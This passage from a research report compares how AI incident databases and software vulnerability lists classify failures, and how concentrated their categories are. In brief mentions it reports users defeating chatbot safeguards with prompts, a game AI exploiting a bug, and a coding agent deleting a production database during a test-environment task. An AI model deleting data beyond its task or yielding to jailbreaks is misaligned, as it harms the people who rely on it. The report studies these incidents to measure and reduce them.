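Mylius's early spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The most detailed validation since then is a ten-incident pilot in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers classified the incidents independently, then resolved their differences to produce consensus labels. Their independent classifications often differed, with a weighted kappa (which penalises large differences more than small ones) of 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU AI Act's risk levels.

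Eight models classified the same incidents. Several matched the reviewers' level of agreement on severity, on the broad type of risk and on the tracker's "causal" categories. The EU risk levels were much harder, and four models agreed with the consensus there less often than chance would predict. The team had Claude Opus 4.6 examine the errors and propose clarifications to the instructions. With the revised instructions, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level on all five taxonomies.

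This is encouraging, but the team tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them, and changing one label moves some of the scores by ten percentage points. The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans a larger study with separate test cases.

The comparison with humans also favors the models. It compares each model's agreement with the consensus to the two reviewers' agreement with each other, although the reviewers helped create that consensus. Suppose the reviewers agree on seven incidents out of ten and settle the other three by adopting one reviewer's label. Each reviewer then matches the consensus on 8.5 incidents on average. A model that matches it on seven would reach the "human" level while doing worse than the reviewers do on average.

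*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* uses a fairer design, comparing the model with each human separately and the humans with one another. It covers only two topics, with three to six pairs of human raters on each, and describes the exercise as a sanity check. One comparison between a model and a human produced a perfect kappa of 1.0, but the researchers did not rely on this result because they suspected that the rater had seen the model's labels.

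Classifying incidents with several models can show which labels are uncertain. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, three models independently classified 6,639 incidents, and the researchers recorded whether the models agreed. The researchers were less confident in the results for 342 journalistic summaries of AI harms than in those for security incidents. AIID consists largely of such journalism, so a classifier that works well on security records may do worse on AIID. Models may also make the same mistakes, so human coders should check some of the cases on which all the models agree.

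A more basic limitation for a weakness taxonomy is that the tracker's "causal" categories do not identify the technical cause of a failure. They record whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether this was intentional and whether it happened before or after deployment. The closest category elsewhere in the tracker, "lack of capability or robustness", is broad enough to cover both a mistranslated greeting and a car that fails to detect a cyclist. A language model could apply GMF's causes instead, but the pilot does not show how well it would do so. The pilot's reviewers used only the reports, whereas GMF annotators are expected to add specialist knowledge.

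### Why the high-risk share fell

Trends in the tracker are also hard to interpret because the classifier may have changed. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's older *Risk Classification Overview* page put 35% of incidents in the EU AI Act's high-risk class and 3% in the unacceptable class. The initiative's current page gives 26% and 5%, and neither page explains the difference.

New incidents probably account for some of the fall. The older page attributed 57% of the risks reported in 2025 to malicious actors, compared with 35% across the whole dataset. Many of these cases involve deepfakes, which often fall under the Act's lighter transparency rules.

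However, new incidents are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The older page gave 426 incidents as 35% of the total, so the total was about 1,217. The high-risk share also happened to be 35%, so about 426 incidents were high-risk too. If the current percentages refer to the 1,600 incidents on the tracker's front page, about 416 are high-risk now. At the old rate, about 130 of the roughly 380 new incidents would be high-risk. Even allowing for rounding, almost none of them could be unless some older incidents no longer count as high-risk.

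The more likely explanation is that new incidents were added and some old ones were relabeled. A new model or new instructions could have changed the labels, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative has not said which version of the classifier produced each figure. Its June update still listed a full reclassification with the revised instructions as a next step. The Initiative could settle the question by running both versions on the same 1,217 incidents, since any difference in the results would come from the classifier.

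## How AI incidents are distributed across failure categories

In most published counts of AI incidents, two groups are large: incidents where a system did its job badly, and incidents where people used AI to deceive or harm others. The size of each group varies between counts, and some categories that are prominent in one count are almost absent from another. These differences arise partly because the counts include different incidents and partly because they use different categories and labelling rules.

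### The 874-incident study

In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) compared the failures that worry software developers with those recorded in AIID. They interviewed people who build products on pre-trained models, which another organisation has already trained on large datasets. From 16 of these interviews they derived eight categories of concern. On 13 January 2025 they downloaded all 874 incidents then in AIID, and two researchers assigned each incident to one or more of the eight categories.

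| Category | Incidents | Share of 874 incidents | Share of 1,350 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability and robustness | 440 | 50% | 33% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 283 | 32% | 21% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 270 | 31% | 20% |
| Malicious use | 242 | 28% | 18% |
| Fine-tuning data | 66 | 8% | 5% |
| Data management | 27 | 3% | 2% |
| Data leakage and privacy breaches | 18 | 2% | 1% |
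| Pre-training data | 4 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The reliability category includes incidents in which driverless cars run red lights or misidentify objects. Irresponsible use includes trusting a system too much, such as letting software fire employees without human review.

The shares of incidents add up to about 155%, because the average incident has 1.5 labels.

After two practice rounds of 50 incidents each, the coders reached a kappa of 0.71, indicating good agreement. They then labelled the remaining incidents independently, 100 at a time, and resolved disagreements as they went. This overall figure does not show how well they agreed on rare categories such as pre-training data.

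Developers ranked their concerns in almost the opposite order to the incident counts. In a survey of 86 practitioners, problems in fine-tuning data (the data used to adapt a model to a particular task) received the highest average importance score of the eight concerns, 4.56 out of 5. Irresponsible use received the lowest, 4.21, but appeared in four times as many incidents as fine-tuning data problems. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers pay too little attention to misuse. They say the counts for data failures are low because the database mostly records what users experience.

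Another reason to distrust the low numbers for data is that the eight categories describe different stages of the same failure. Suppose a face recognition system learned from too few photographs of dark-skinned people and later matched an innocent man to a suspect. A news report will describe the false match, so a coder will probably choose reliability or biased output. The coder can add a data label only if someone investigated the training set. Four incidents out of 874 are therefore weak evidence of how often pre-training data causes failures.

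### Known and potential causes

GMF annotators label technical causes directly, and data problems are much more prominent in the results. The AI Incident Database lists the most frequent known causes separately from the most frequent potential causes.

| Known cause | Incidents | Potential cause | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization failure | 68 | Limited dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 | Distributional bias | 25 |
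| Lack of transparency | 42 | Generalization failure | 24 |
| Distributional bias | 39 | Incomplete data attribute capture | 20 |
| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

A generalization failure occurs when a model performs well on its training examples but makes errors on new ones. Underfitting occurs when a model is too simple, or has had too little training, to capture the pattern in its data.

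Only one of the five leading known causes, distributional bias, is clearly about data, compared with three of the five leading potential causes. This may be because outsiders can see that a system failed in unfamiliar conditions but have to infer what was missing from its training set. A researcher who discards potential labels out of caution will therefore lose much of the evidence about data-related causes.

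The page shows only the top five causes in each list, so the full distribution requires the database download. The visible figures are still enough to identify the two most common causes when known and potential labels count equally. Assuming that no incident has the same cause in both lists, generalization failure has 92 incidents and distributional bias has 64. A cause missing from the known list can have at most 36 known labels, and one missing from the potential list can have at most 15 potential labels, so no other cause can exceed 62 incidents. Including potential labels moves distributional bias from fourth place to second.

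This ranking reflects the mix of incidents in the GMF entries. The most common goal is autonomous driving, with 37 incidents, compared with 18 for chatbots. The most common known technology is visual object detection, with 74. Generalization failure is a natural diagnosis when a vision system fails on an unusual road, but it may not rank first among recent chatbot incidents.

Like AVID's matrix, the list mixes causes with other kinds of categories. "Misinformation generation hazard" describes something a system might produce. Lack of transparency makes a fault harder to find, but it may not have caused the harm.

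### Six ways that AI leads to harm

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a CSET report, classifies incidents by how the use of AI led to harm. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already studied, then applied them to a new random sample of 200 from AIID.

| Mechanism | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds a system to do harm | An app that creates fake nude images of real people |
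| AI misuse | A user does harm against the developer's intentions | Forum users imitate celebrities' voices to spread hate |
| Attack on an AI system | An attacker exploits the system | Users write prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards |
| AI failure | The system makes errors, malfunctions or produces biased output | An Arkansas algorithm miscalculates care hours for disabled people |
| Failure of human oversight | People do not catch or overrule the system's mistake | Reviewers accept unfounded accusations of cheating |
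| Integration harm | A working system has harmful side effects where it is deployed | Scheduling software gives Starbucks staff unpredictable hours |

AI failure contributed to 89 of the 200 randomly sampled incidents, or 45%. The share in the whole database was probably between 38% and 51%. That range accounts only for sampling error, not for labelling mistakes or gaps in AIID's coverage.

In another 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built one for a harmful purpose. At least 24% of the sample therefore involved one of these two kinds of deliberate harm. The distinction matters for prevention because developers can add safeguards to an ordinary model, but someone who builds a "nudify" app doesn't want to prevent the harm.

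Hoffmann found that most incidents had unintentional causes. She treated doubtful cases as unintentional unless there was evidence of intent, which makes deliberate harm look somewhat rarer. Negligence is one source of doubt, because a company may ignore an obvious danger without wanting to hurt anyone.

An incident can have several mechanisms, as the cheating case shows. A testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had sat English exams on behalf of visa applicants. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Human reviewers still ruled more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the UK government cancelled visas. Better software would have helped, and so would a rule to stop the process when nearly every recording was flagged.

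### Risk domains and intent

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker sorts AIID's incidents into seven risk domains and their subdomains, with only one label allowed per taxonomy. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that no taxonomy has covered the full database in practice, while the MIT AI Risk Initiative describes all of AIID's incidents as classified. The copy of the labels on AIID's website is partial, covering 988 incidents, but it gives exact counts.

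| Risk domain | Incidents | Share of 988 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 29% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 | 26% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 22% |
| Misinformation | 109 | 11% |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 8% |
| The other two domains together | 40 | 4% |

The subdomains add less detail than one would expect from their number. Of the 261 system failures, which make up the second-largest domain, 253 are in the subdomain "lack of capability or robustness", so the breakdown does little to help someone looking for technical flaws.

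The two smallest domains, human-computer interaction (which includes overreliance on AI) and socioeconomic and environmental harm, together have only 40 incidents. Gao and colleagues found irresponsible or unintended use, which also includes overreliance, in 270 of 874 incidents. Their category is broader, but the labelling rule probably explains much of the gap. If a driver trusts a driver-assistance system that then steers into a barrier, two labels can record both the overreliance and the system failure. With only one label, the crash will usually be recorded as a system failure, and the overreliance won't be counted.

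The AI Incident Database page lists 560 incidents as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as other. "Intentional" means that the outcome was an expected result of pursuing some goal, which is broader than malice. Only 283 incidents are in the malicious-actors domain, so at least 133 intentional ones fall in other domains. These could include cases where a developer deliberately programmed a system to treat groups differently.

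*RiskNet* (2026) sorts a separate set of AI incidents from the news into MIT's subdomains, so it can be used to check these results.

| Subdomain | AIID copy | RiskNet |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 26% | 20% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 20% | 12% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 12% | Under 6% |
| False or misleading information | 11% | 11% |
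| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 0.6% | 18% |

Lack of capability ranks first in both AIID and RiskNet, and the figures for false information are nearly the same. But the figures for cyberattacks and weapons differ by a factor of thirty, so a shared list of categories does not guarantee comparable results. RiskNet may have gathered more stories about hacking and war, or the two classifiers may have drawn the boundaries between categories differently. The AIID figure for cyberattacks and weapons is the six incidents left in the malicious-actors domain after subtracting its other two subdomains.

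### Why malicious use has grown

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) found some degree of malicious intent in only 8 of the 92 incidents then in AIID. In three, social media users or creators manipulated AI into showing inappropriate content or producing hate speech. Two involved hacking, and one involved AI-generated video and audio that misrepresented a public official. In the last two, the AI itself could be seen as the malicious party: a video game's AI exploited a bug to overpower human players, and Wikipedia bots fought over edits.

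The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* now tags about half of all incidents as intentional. Comparing that with the 9% from 2021 exaggerates the rise, because the tracker defines intent more broadly. MIT's malicious-actors domain is a closer match to the 2021 measure. It contained 29% of the 988 incidents on AIID's website and 35% of the roughly 1,217 in an older edition of the tracker, which is still at least a threefold rise.

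Much of the increase comes from generated media. Only one of the eight malicious cases in 2021 was a deepfake. Between February and April 2026, AIID added 109 incidents, and its editor Atherton sorted them by type of harm. The largest group was 22 incidents of scams and consumer fraud using synthetic media, and another 11 incidents involved synthetic sexual abuse or harassment. Because a person sorted these incidents, a change in MIT's language model cannot explain the pattern.

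Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, also classified incidents by hand. They labelled 499 generative-AI incidents from AIID and the AIAAIC repository with every failure mode that applied, from a list of 14. Most of the incidents resulted from how people used the systems, and malicious use was common, unlike in earlier work on AI incidents of all kinds. Generative tools make deception easy, so a database will record more misuse as it adds more generative-AI incidents.

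As with the Kosovo cases in the summer 2026 batch, some of the increase reflects where editors looked. Atherton was searching south-eastern European news sources for missed incidents during those three months, and nine of the 22 fraud cases come from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. Without them, fraud would make up 13% of the batch instead of 20%. At least seven of the nine date from 2023 or 2024, so the search also raised the fraud counts for those years in a chart by year of event.

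Changes in classification probably contributed too. Between the 988-incident copy and the edition with about 1,217 incidents, the malicious-actors domain grew by 143 incidents, while the number tagged as intentional rose from 416 to about 620. If no old labels had changed, about nine in ten of the roughly 229 added incidents would have to be intentional, although only about six in ten concerned malicious actors. This is possible, but it seems more likely that some older incidents were relabeled as intentional.

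Relabelling is a less likely explanation for the growth of fraud, because that growth has appeared consistently. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that fraud's share rose every year from 2021 to 2025. An older edition of its timeline also reported a steady rise in false or misleading information since 2022, but the current edition omits that claim. That second trend deserves less confidence if it disappeared because the dataset or classifier changed.

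Over the same years, the share of incidents due to lack of capability or robustness fell. System failures fell from 26% of the earlier 988 incidents to 22% of the later 1,217, but their number rose slightly, from 261 to about 268. Their share fell because the number of other incidents grew faster.

Separating these explanations would require recounting the incidents by the date they occurred, using one classifier and excluding cases found through special searches. Even then, some of the rise could reflect press interest, since Hoffmann notes that misuse of generative AI has driven much of the recent public debate.

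### Failures that companies diagnose themselves

Engineers' own records show a very different distribution. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) analysed 150 failures in systems that combine two or more AI components, such as a language model and a document search. Of these failures, 97 came from open-source projects and 53 from companies. Each had a documented root cause and either affected users or triggered an alert to the on-call engineer.

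| Where the failure began | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of documents or data | 38 | 25% |
| Generation by the model | 31 | 21% |
| Tools that the system calls | 29 | 19% |
| Orchestration of the steps | 28 | 19% |
| Integration between components | 24 | 16% |

None of the five categories dominates, and none concerns deliberate misuse. The incidents are spread evenly partly because the scheme divides them by component. Grouping them by what the user saw might produce one very large category of wrong answers.

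These records suggest that AIID's large reliability category may contain several different kinds of failure. Only about a fifth of the failures in the records began with the model's text generation. The others began elsewhere, such as when a search returned the wrong documents, a tool timed out or an agent retried endlessly. Many of these would look from outside like a bad answer from the model, so a coder working from press articles would put them in the same category.

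The same proportions may not hold for AIID, which includes many other kinds of system. But new incidents increasingly involve this sort of software. Seven of the 109 incidents in Atherton's batch concern agents and workflow tools, including a coding agent that deleted a company's production database while working on a task in a test environment. Poor judgement by the agent, excessive permissions or a missing confirmation step could each cause such a deletion.

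### Results that hold across the studies

The table puts the main counts side by side. "Several" means that an incident could have more than one label.

| Source | Incidents | Labelling | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Yampolskiy | 92 from AIID, 2021 | By hand, for malicious intent | 8 malicious |
| Gao and colleagues | 874 from AIID, January 2025 | By hand, several | Reliability 440; malicious use 242 |
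| GMF | Part of AIID; 188 by 2024 | By hand, several | Generalization failure 68 known, 24 potential |
| Hoffmann | Random 200 from AIID, 2025 | By hand, several | AI failure 89; design or misuse at least 48 |
| Li and colleagues | 499 generative-AI incidents, 2025 | By hand, several | Mostly use-related |
| MIT labels on AIID's website | 988 from AIID | Language model, one domain | Malicious actors 283; system failures 261 |
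| MIT AI Risk Initiative, older edition | About 1,217 from AIID | Language model, one domain | Malicious actors 426; system failures 22% |
| *RiskNet* | News incidents, 2026 | Automated, MIT subdomains | Lack of capability 20%; cyberattacks and weapons 18% |
| *Compound AI System Reliability* | 150 production failures, 2026 | By root cause, one component | Retrieval 38; generation 31 |

Unreliable performance is the largest category across several classification schemes: in Gao and colleagues' study, in GMF's known causes, in Hoffmann's sample, in RiskNet and among the subdomains of the 988 incidents. Its share ranges from 20% to 50%, depending on how broad the category is and whether incidents can have several labels. In the older tracker edition, however, fraud alone had 329 incidents, more than all system failures combined.

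The finding that malicious use accounts for a large minority of incidents is also fairly robust. Human coders found it in 28% of 874 incidents, and a language model using different categories classified 29% of 988 incidents under malicious actors. Both samples come from AIID, so this agreement is stronger evidence about the database than about AI harm in general.

How records are selected can change which technologies appear most important. *SoK* (May, Krüger and Leich, 2024) narrowed about 2,400 entries from four databases to 240 incidents that threatened safety or security between 2014 and 2023. Autonomous driving and robots for process automation were especially prominent. In Atherton's 2026 batch, by contrast, failures in the physical world account for only 7 of 109.

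Two other results depend heavily on the classification scheme. Data problems are rare when coders label what the public experienced and common when annotators infer technical causes. Overreliance is common when an incident can have several labels and almost never recorded when it can have only one. Anyone who used the tracker alone to set priorities would probably neglect both.

When incidents are underreported, a database may still give a minimum count for a category, but not a minimum share. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that databases probably give a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, even if they overcount some incidents. If the labels are right, we can therefore say that "at least 242 incidents involved malicious use", but not that "at least 28% of AI incidents involve malicious use", because the missing incidents may be mostly of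 other kinds.

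## How concentrated software vulnerability records are

Software vulnerability records cluster in a few weakness types. Cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs an attacker's code, accounts for thousands of new CVE records a year, while most types account for very few. The degree of concentration depends on the list of types analysts use to classify records and on whether they count flaws or attacks.

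### Common and rare weaknesses

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) is a US government service that adds severity scores and CWE labels to CVE records. Galhardo, Mell and colleagues examined its 17,308 CVE records for 2019 in *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses* (2020). The labels covered 124 weakness types. When the researchers ordered the types from rarest to most common, the counts rose slowly until about the 100th type and then climbed almost vertically.

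They describe this curve as "somewhat resembling" a power law. In a power law, the number of types with at least a given count falls by the same factor each time that count doubles. Other skewed distributions can look much the same on a graph, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the counts follow a power law.

At the time, NVD's analysts classified vulnerabilities using a simplified list that MITRE had made for this purpose, which contained 124 of CWE's 839 weaknesses. The other 715 had little chance of appearing in the records, so their absence doesn't show that 15% of weaknesses caused every vulnerability. The uneven counts among the 124 are still evidence of concentration.

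### How MITRE ranks weaknesses

MITRE's annual Top 25 combines frequency and severity in one score:

*score = normalised frequency × normalised severity × 100*

MITRE normalises frequency and severity, which is meant to put both on a scale from 0 to 1. For frequency, it subtracts the smallest count of any weakness from the given weakness's count, then divides by the difference between the largest and smallest counts. For severity, it does much the same with the weakness's average score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates how easily someone can exploit a flaw and how much damage that would do.

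MITRE's formula appears to weight frequency and severity equally, but Galhardo and colleagues found that frequency almost alone decided the ranking. They compared top lists of every length from one entry to 124. MITRE's list differed from a list based only on frequency by at most three entries, but from a list based only on severity by up to 23. The official top 20 was exactly the 20 most frequent weaknesses and included only one of the ten most severe.

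The reason is that frequency varies far more than severity. One weakness can easily have 100 times as many records as another, whereas normalised severity ranged only from 0.28 to 0.97 in the 2019 data. To narrow the gap, the researchers take the natural logarithm of each count twice:

*adjusted frequency = ln(ln(count)) / ln(ln(largest count))*

Weaknesses with one or two records receive zero. The researchers also rescale severity so that the averages span 0 to 1. The table shows how the logarithms affect three invented weaknesses. It keeps severity the same under both formulas and assumes the smallest count is zero.

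| Weakness | Records | Normalised severity | MITRE's score | Score with double logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 0.4 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 200 | 0.9 | 9 | 74 |
| C | 20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 49 |

With the correction, even weakness C outranks A, although A has 100 times as many records. That may suit a security team looking for severe flaws, but measuring concentration requires the raw counts, because the double logarithm is designed to flatten the differences between them.

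MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) still multiplies frequency by severity. MITRE argues that a mistake developers rarely make doesn't belong on the list, however serious its consequences. @IT's *「認可の欠落」が4位に急浮上 「最も危険な脆弱性Top 25」MITREが公開* (2026) lists the 2025 scores, which fall from 60.38 for cross-site scripting to 28.72 for SQL injection and 2.54 for the 25th entry. The first score is about 24 times the last. If average severity still varies by a factor of about three or four, as it did in 2019, most of that gap must come from frequency.

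### What share the top 25 hold

The 2025 CWE Top 25 list draws on 39,080 CVE records published between June 2024 and June 2025. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), its 25 weaknesses received 28,336 mappings, each of which assigns one weakness to one record. A record can have several mappings or none, so the ratio of mappings to records, 73%, is not the share of records with a top 25 weakness.

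The correct denominator is the total number of mappings. MITRE's commentary on the list does not give this total, but other figures narrow its possible range. MITRE's *2025 “On the Cusp” Weaknesses Insights* reports 571 weaknesses in the full dataset and 3,199 mappings for those ranked 26th to 40th. The 531 weaknesses ranked below 40th have at least one mapping each.

| Average mappings for each of the other 531 weaknesses | Total mappings | Share held by the top 25 |
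|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,066 | 88% |
| 10 | 36,845 | 77% |
| 20 | 42,155 | 67% |
| 47 | 56,492 | 50% |

The 25 weaknesses on MITRE's list therefore received at most 88% of all mappings. For their share to fall below half, the dataset would need about 56,700 mappings, or 1.45 per record, counting any records that have no label, which seems unlikely. These 25 weaknesses are about 4% of those in the data and under 3% of the more than 900 in CWE, yet they probably received over half of all mappings. The 25 most frequent weaknesses would have at least as large a share, since MITRE also considers severity when it chooses its list.

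MITRE's news page for 2026, last updated on 28 October, has no announcement of a new Top 25. The previous edition came out in December. A surge in discoveries could make the next one look different. According to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, and attributes most of what it sees to AI-assisted research. If AI tools find some types of flaw more easily than others, the distribution could change even if developers make the same mistakes as before.

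### How the list of types changes the count

Until 2025, MITRE converted each label to the nearest entry in the simplified list, which had grown to 130 weaknesses, so a record labelled with a more specific weakness counted towards a broader one. In 2025 MITRE began counting the labels as assigned, and its dataset now contains more than four times as many weaknesses as the simplified list.

CWE-269, improper privilege management, shows the effect. It covers mistakes in how a program assigns and checks users' rights, and it had 219 records in the 2025 data. MITRE calculates that it would have had 633 if records for its more specific descendants had counted towards it. One of those descendants is CWE-250, which covers programs that run with more privileges than they need and had 88 records. Counting the same vulnerabilities this way would probably have put CWE-269 in the top 25.

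Between the 2024 and 2025 lists, CWE-119, the broad entry for errors at the limits of a memory buffer, dropped out of the top 25, and three specific kinds of buffer overflow entered it. The main change was in how MITRE counts these errors, so the new entries are not evidence that developers had started causing more buffer overflows.

The new method also ranks overlapping types as separate entries, so the 25 entries are not all separate mistakes. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks out-of-bounds write fifth and one of its descendants, heap-based buffer overflow, 16th. Improper access control, one of CWE's most abstract entries, is 19th.

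*A Suite of Metrics for Calculating the Most Significant Security Relevant Software Flaw Types* (Mell and Gueye, 2020) identifies a related problem in the 2019 data. NVD's analysts gave each record only the most specific label they could, so broad weaknesses looked rarer than they were. Mell and Gueye instead counted each record under its own weakness and every broader one above it, which raised the average from 88 to 295 records per weakness.

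However, it also favoured broad weaknesses. Classes, the broadest type, made up only 29% of the simplified list, but their number in the top 25 rose from eight to 16. Mell and Gueye therefore rank classes separately from more specific weaknesses. The counts also cannot be added to calculate shares, because one record can count at several levels. An average of 295 across 123 weaknesses implies about 36,000 assignments, nearly three times the 12,760 vulnerabilities that NVD had fully analysed.

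### How labelling habits affect the ranking

One organisation can noticeably affect the totals. When MITRE reviewed the 2025 data, it found a high-volume CVE Numbering Authority that often labelled a record with both a specific weakness and its parent. Because each label was counted, this inflated the totals for the broader weaknesses until MITRE removed the duplicates.

The same review flagged 9,468 records, 24% of the dataset, whose labels seemed too broad or conflicted with keywords in the vulnerability's description. MITRE asked the numbering authorities to check these records and received answers on 26% of them. Its team then examined only some of the rest, so doubtful labels remain in the published counts.

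Closer examination can also reveal more variety. CWE-CVE Benchmark's *Top25 2022, 2023 EDA* reports that relabelling the records behind two earlier Top 25 lists increased the number of distinct labels from 242 to 481. After the relabelling, 5% of the labels were "unsure" and 7% indicated too little information.

Alec Summers, who leads the CVE and CWE projects at MITRE, says in Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns* (2026) that some people make the more basic mistake of choosing a weakness by a vulnerability's impact instead of the condition that caused it. He also says labels are becoming more precise, partly because more of them now come from the organisations that publish the records and know the products.

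### Which weaknesses attackers exploit

A weakness can be common without attackers using it often. CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. In *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026), MITRE applied its usual formula to 182 records from this catalogue, covering June 2024 to June 2025, and obtained a very different ranking.

| Weakness | Rank in the Top 25 | Known exploited vulnerabilities | Rank among exploited vulnerabilities |
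|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| SQL injection | 2 | 4 | Outside the top 10 |
| Cross-site request forgery | 3 | 0 | Outside the top 10 |
| Missing authorization | 4 | 0 | Outside the top 10 |
| Out-of-bounds write | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| Use after free | 7 | 14 | 2 |
| Operating system command injection | 9 | 20 | 1 |
| Missing authentication for a critical function | 21 | 11 | 4 |

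Command injection lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine, which may explain why it ranks first among exploited vulnerabilities. MITRE suggests that attackers favour flaws this useful, while code-scanning tools make other types easy to find and report. Part of the difference may also be that some attacks are harder to detect. Cross-site request forgery, which tricks a logged-in user into sending a valid request, takes place partly outside the defender's network, so a zero in the table doesn't prove that nobody exploited the weakness.

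A CISA review published in August 2026 found that 41.5% of the exploited vulnerabilities in the catalogue map to "stubborn weaknesses", which have been in the Top 25 nearly every year since 2019 (Help Net Security, *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, 2026). Developers who worked only on these weaknesses would leave more than half of the entries unaddressed. CISA also warns that many exploited vulnerabilities involve several weaknesses and advises developers to fix the ones that attackers commonly exploit together.

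Mell, Bojanova and Galhardo (2024), in *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild*, estimated how likely attackers were to exploit each of 130 weaknesses within 30 days. They started with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a machine-learning service that estimates this chance for individual vulnerabilities, and combined the estimates for every vulnerability with the same weakness:

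*chance for the weakness = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)*

Each *p* is the chance that attackers exploit a particular vulnerability. If a weakness has three vulnerabilities with a 2% chance each, the result is about 6%. With 300 such vulnerabilities, it is 99.8%. It can therefore be almost certain that attackers will exploit a common weakness at least once, even if they ignore nearly all of its vulnerabilities.

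The researchers repeated the calculation weekly from April 2021 to March 2024. Ten weaknesses, or 8%, had an estimated probability of 1.00 throughout, and another 56 stayed above 0.90. The probabilities for most of the others varied considerably. The rank correlation between a weakness's average probability and its number of vulnerabilities was 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Mell and colleagues do not consider frequency a substitute for exploitation data. They measure the probability that at least one of a weakness's vulnerabilities is exploited. This probability averaged 0.51 for a weakness involving failed attempts to give up privileges, which had only 19 vulnerabilities, and 0.41 for one involving faulty integrity checks, which had 97. The measure does not show how attacks are distributed across weaknesses, because a weakness behind one attack and a weakness behind a million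 can both score 1.00.

### A few vulnerabilities receive most attacks

Attack counts are available for individual vulnerabilities, and these can be extremely concentrated. In *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation*, Allodi analysed 75.8 million attacks that Symantec's security products recorded between July 2009 and December 2012. The attacks targeted 374 vulnerabilities in four groups of software.

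| Software | Vulnerabilities | Attacks on the top 5% | Attacks on the top 10% | Attacks on the top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 87 | 91.3% | 96.5% | 99.6% |
| Productivity software | 146 | 94.4% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| Browsers | 55 | 68.2% | 91.3% | 97.1% |
| Plugins | 86 | 24% | 31% | 46.9% |

Four or five flaws, or five per cent of the Windows vulnerabilities, received about 43 million attacks, more than half of those in the entire study. Plugins such as Flash Player did not fit this pattern, and Allodi traces the exception to Java vulnerabilities from before 2009. Allodi tentatively attributes the overall pattern to a "work-averse attacker", who presumably has little reason to develop a new exploit while an old one still works. Statistical tests neither confirmed nor ruled out a power law for the data as a whole.

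These percentages are not comparable with the Top 25's share of mappings, which measures how vulnerabilities are distributed across weaknesses. Attacks, like AI incidents, are events, so in that respect attack counts resemble incident counts more closely than CVE records do. But Allodi's data come mainly from consumer products and include few attacks aimed at a particular organisation. They also exclude vulnerabilities that nobody attacked. Including those would make the concentration look even greater, because it would add vulnerabilities but no attacks.

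## Measuring concentration and comparing AI with software

The four largest categories in Gao and colleagues' study hold 91.5% of the labels given to 874 AI incidents. The 25 weaknesses on MITRE's list account for at most 88% of software mappings. AI failures may be more concentrated than software flaws, but these percentages are poor evidence for it, because the first is based on eight broad categories and the second on hundreds of narrow ones.

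### Four measures and what they miss

The simplest measure is the top-k share, the percentage of labels in the *k* largest categories. If *N* is the total number of labels and the categories run from largest to smallest, then

*top-k share = (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ) / N*

This is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how the labels are spread within the top *k*. For example, GCVE publishes a list of how many vulnerability records map to each CWE weakness type. A copy from July 2026 has about 730 types and 147,365 mappings, and the top 25 types account for 67.5% of the mappings. *Understanding Software Vulnerabilities in the Maven Ecosystem* (2025) reports almost the same share, 69%, for the top 25 types in a large collection of Java libraries. But the most common type accounts for 16% of the mappings in GCVE's list and only 8% in the Maven data.

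A second measure uses every category. Divide each category's count by *N* to get its share *p*, square the shares and add them up:

*sum of squared shares = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₘ²*

Here *m* is the number of categories. The result is the chance that two labels picked at random, with replacement, belong to the same category. Economists use the same sum to measure how much a few firms dominate a market.

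Its reciprocal is easier to interpret:

*effective number of categories = 1 / sum of squared shares*

The effective number is five when five categories are equally common, and close to one when one of them contains nearly all the cases. Neither version of the measure is sensitive to rare categories, because squaring a small share makes it tiny. Counting rare failures directly is a better way to tell whether they are becoming more common.

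The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, compares the sizes of the categories with one another. With the categories in order from smallest to largest,

*Gini = [(1 − m)n₁ + (3 − m)n₂ + … + (m − 1)nₘ] / (m × N)*

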